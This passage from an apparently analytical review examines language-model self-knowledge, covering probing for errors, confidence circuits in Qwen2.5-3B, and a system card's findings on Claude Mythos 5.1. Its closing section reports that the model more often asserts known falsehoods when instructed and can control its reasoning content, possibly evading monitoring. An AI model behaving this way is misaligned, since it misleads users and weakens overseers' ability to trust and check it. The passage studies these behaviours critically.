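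Different introductions caused errors on different facts. In *HACK*, any two kinds of prompt shared only 29 to 47 percent of their combined errors. Yet a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity under one kind of prompt detected errors under another kind almost as well as a classifier trained on that other kind, with a difference of less than 5 percent. This is good evidence that the models contain information about such errors that remains detectable when the prompt changes. It doesn't show that the models can report or use this information, because the researchers needed graded answers to train the classifier.

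Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, examined how two models with 3 billion parameters produce a stated confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced a model's wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and traced which of the model's components caused its confidence to fall. They repeated this for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three rewordings of the confidence question. Of the ten most important components under the original wording, eight were also in the top ten for "How certain are you that it is correct?", seven for another rewording and six for the remaining one. Chance would give an overlap of only about three, even if all ten came from the model's 36 feed-forward layers, the main type of component involved.

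The same parts of the model therefore seem to produce stated confidence under each wording, although the size of the fall varied by a factor of about three. But the researchers conclude that these parts respond to the answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is right. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", the wrong but plausible "priest" or the absurd "board game". Across many such questions, all three kinds of replacement lowered the model's preference for high numbers by similar amounts (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 on the study's scale).

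This result depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They analyzed only questions on which the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and left out those on which it raised confidence. When they examined the excluded questions separately, none of the top ten components matched those from the first analysis. Other parts of the model may therefore respond to correctness.

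Weakening the components improved calibration, but that alone does not show better self-knowledge. For Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU, the best setting lowered ECE from 0.281 to 0.188. The Brier score was still 0.263, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would get by always stating 50 percent confidence.

### What one developer reports about its own model

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model with different safeguards. According to the executive summary of their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer without looking anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. The summary doesn't give the prompt for this test or results with any other prompt.

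A model with the same knowledge but a lower threshold for answering would produce the same pattern. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, nearly equal scores mean that about half of the extra answers from the model that abstains less were right. Forcing both models to answer every question would show whether their knowledge also differed. Another prompt might change which model abstains less, just as stating a rule on SimpleQA reversed the order of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on overall accuracy.

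Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt tells it to state something it knows is untrue, and it expects little harm, it complies more often than those models do. The pressure comes from the prompt, so the rate could change with other prompts. The finding is compatible with good self-knowledge, because a model can recognize a claim as false and still assert it when told to.

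Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This affects how much weight to give to doubts in written reasoning, like those that Kirichenko and colleagues found. If a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, the absence of doubt there is weaker evidence that it has no information about a likely error.

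The summary reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A similar comparison on factual questions, with and without permission to say "I don't know", would show whether Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 under both prompts or only one.
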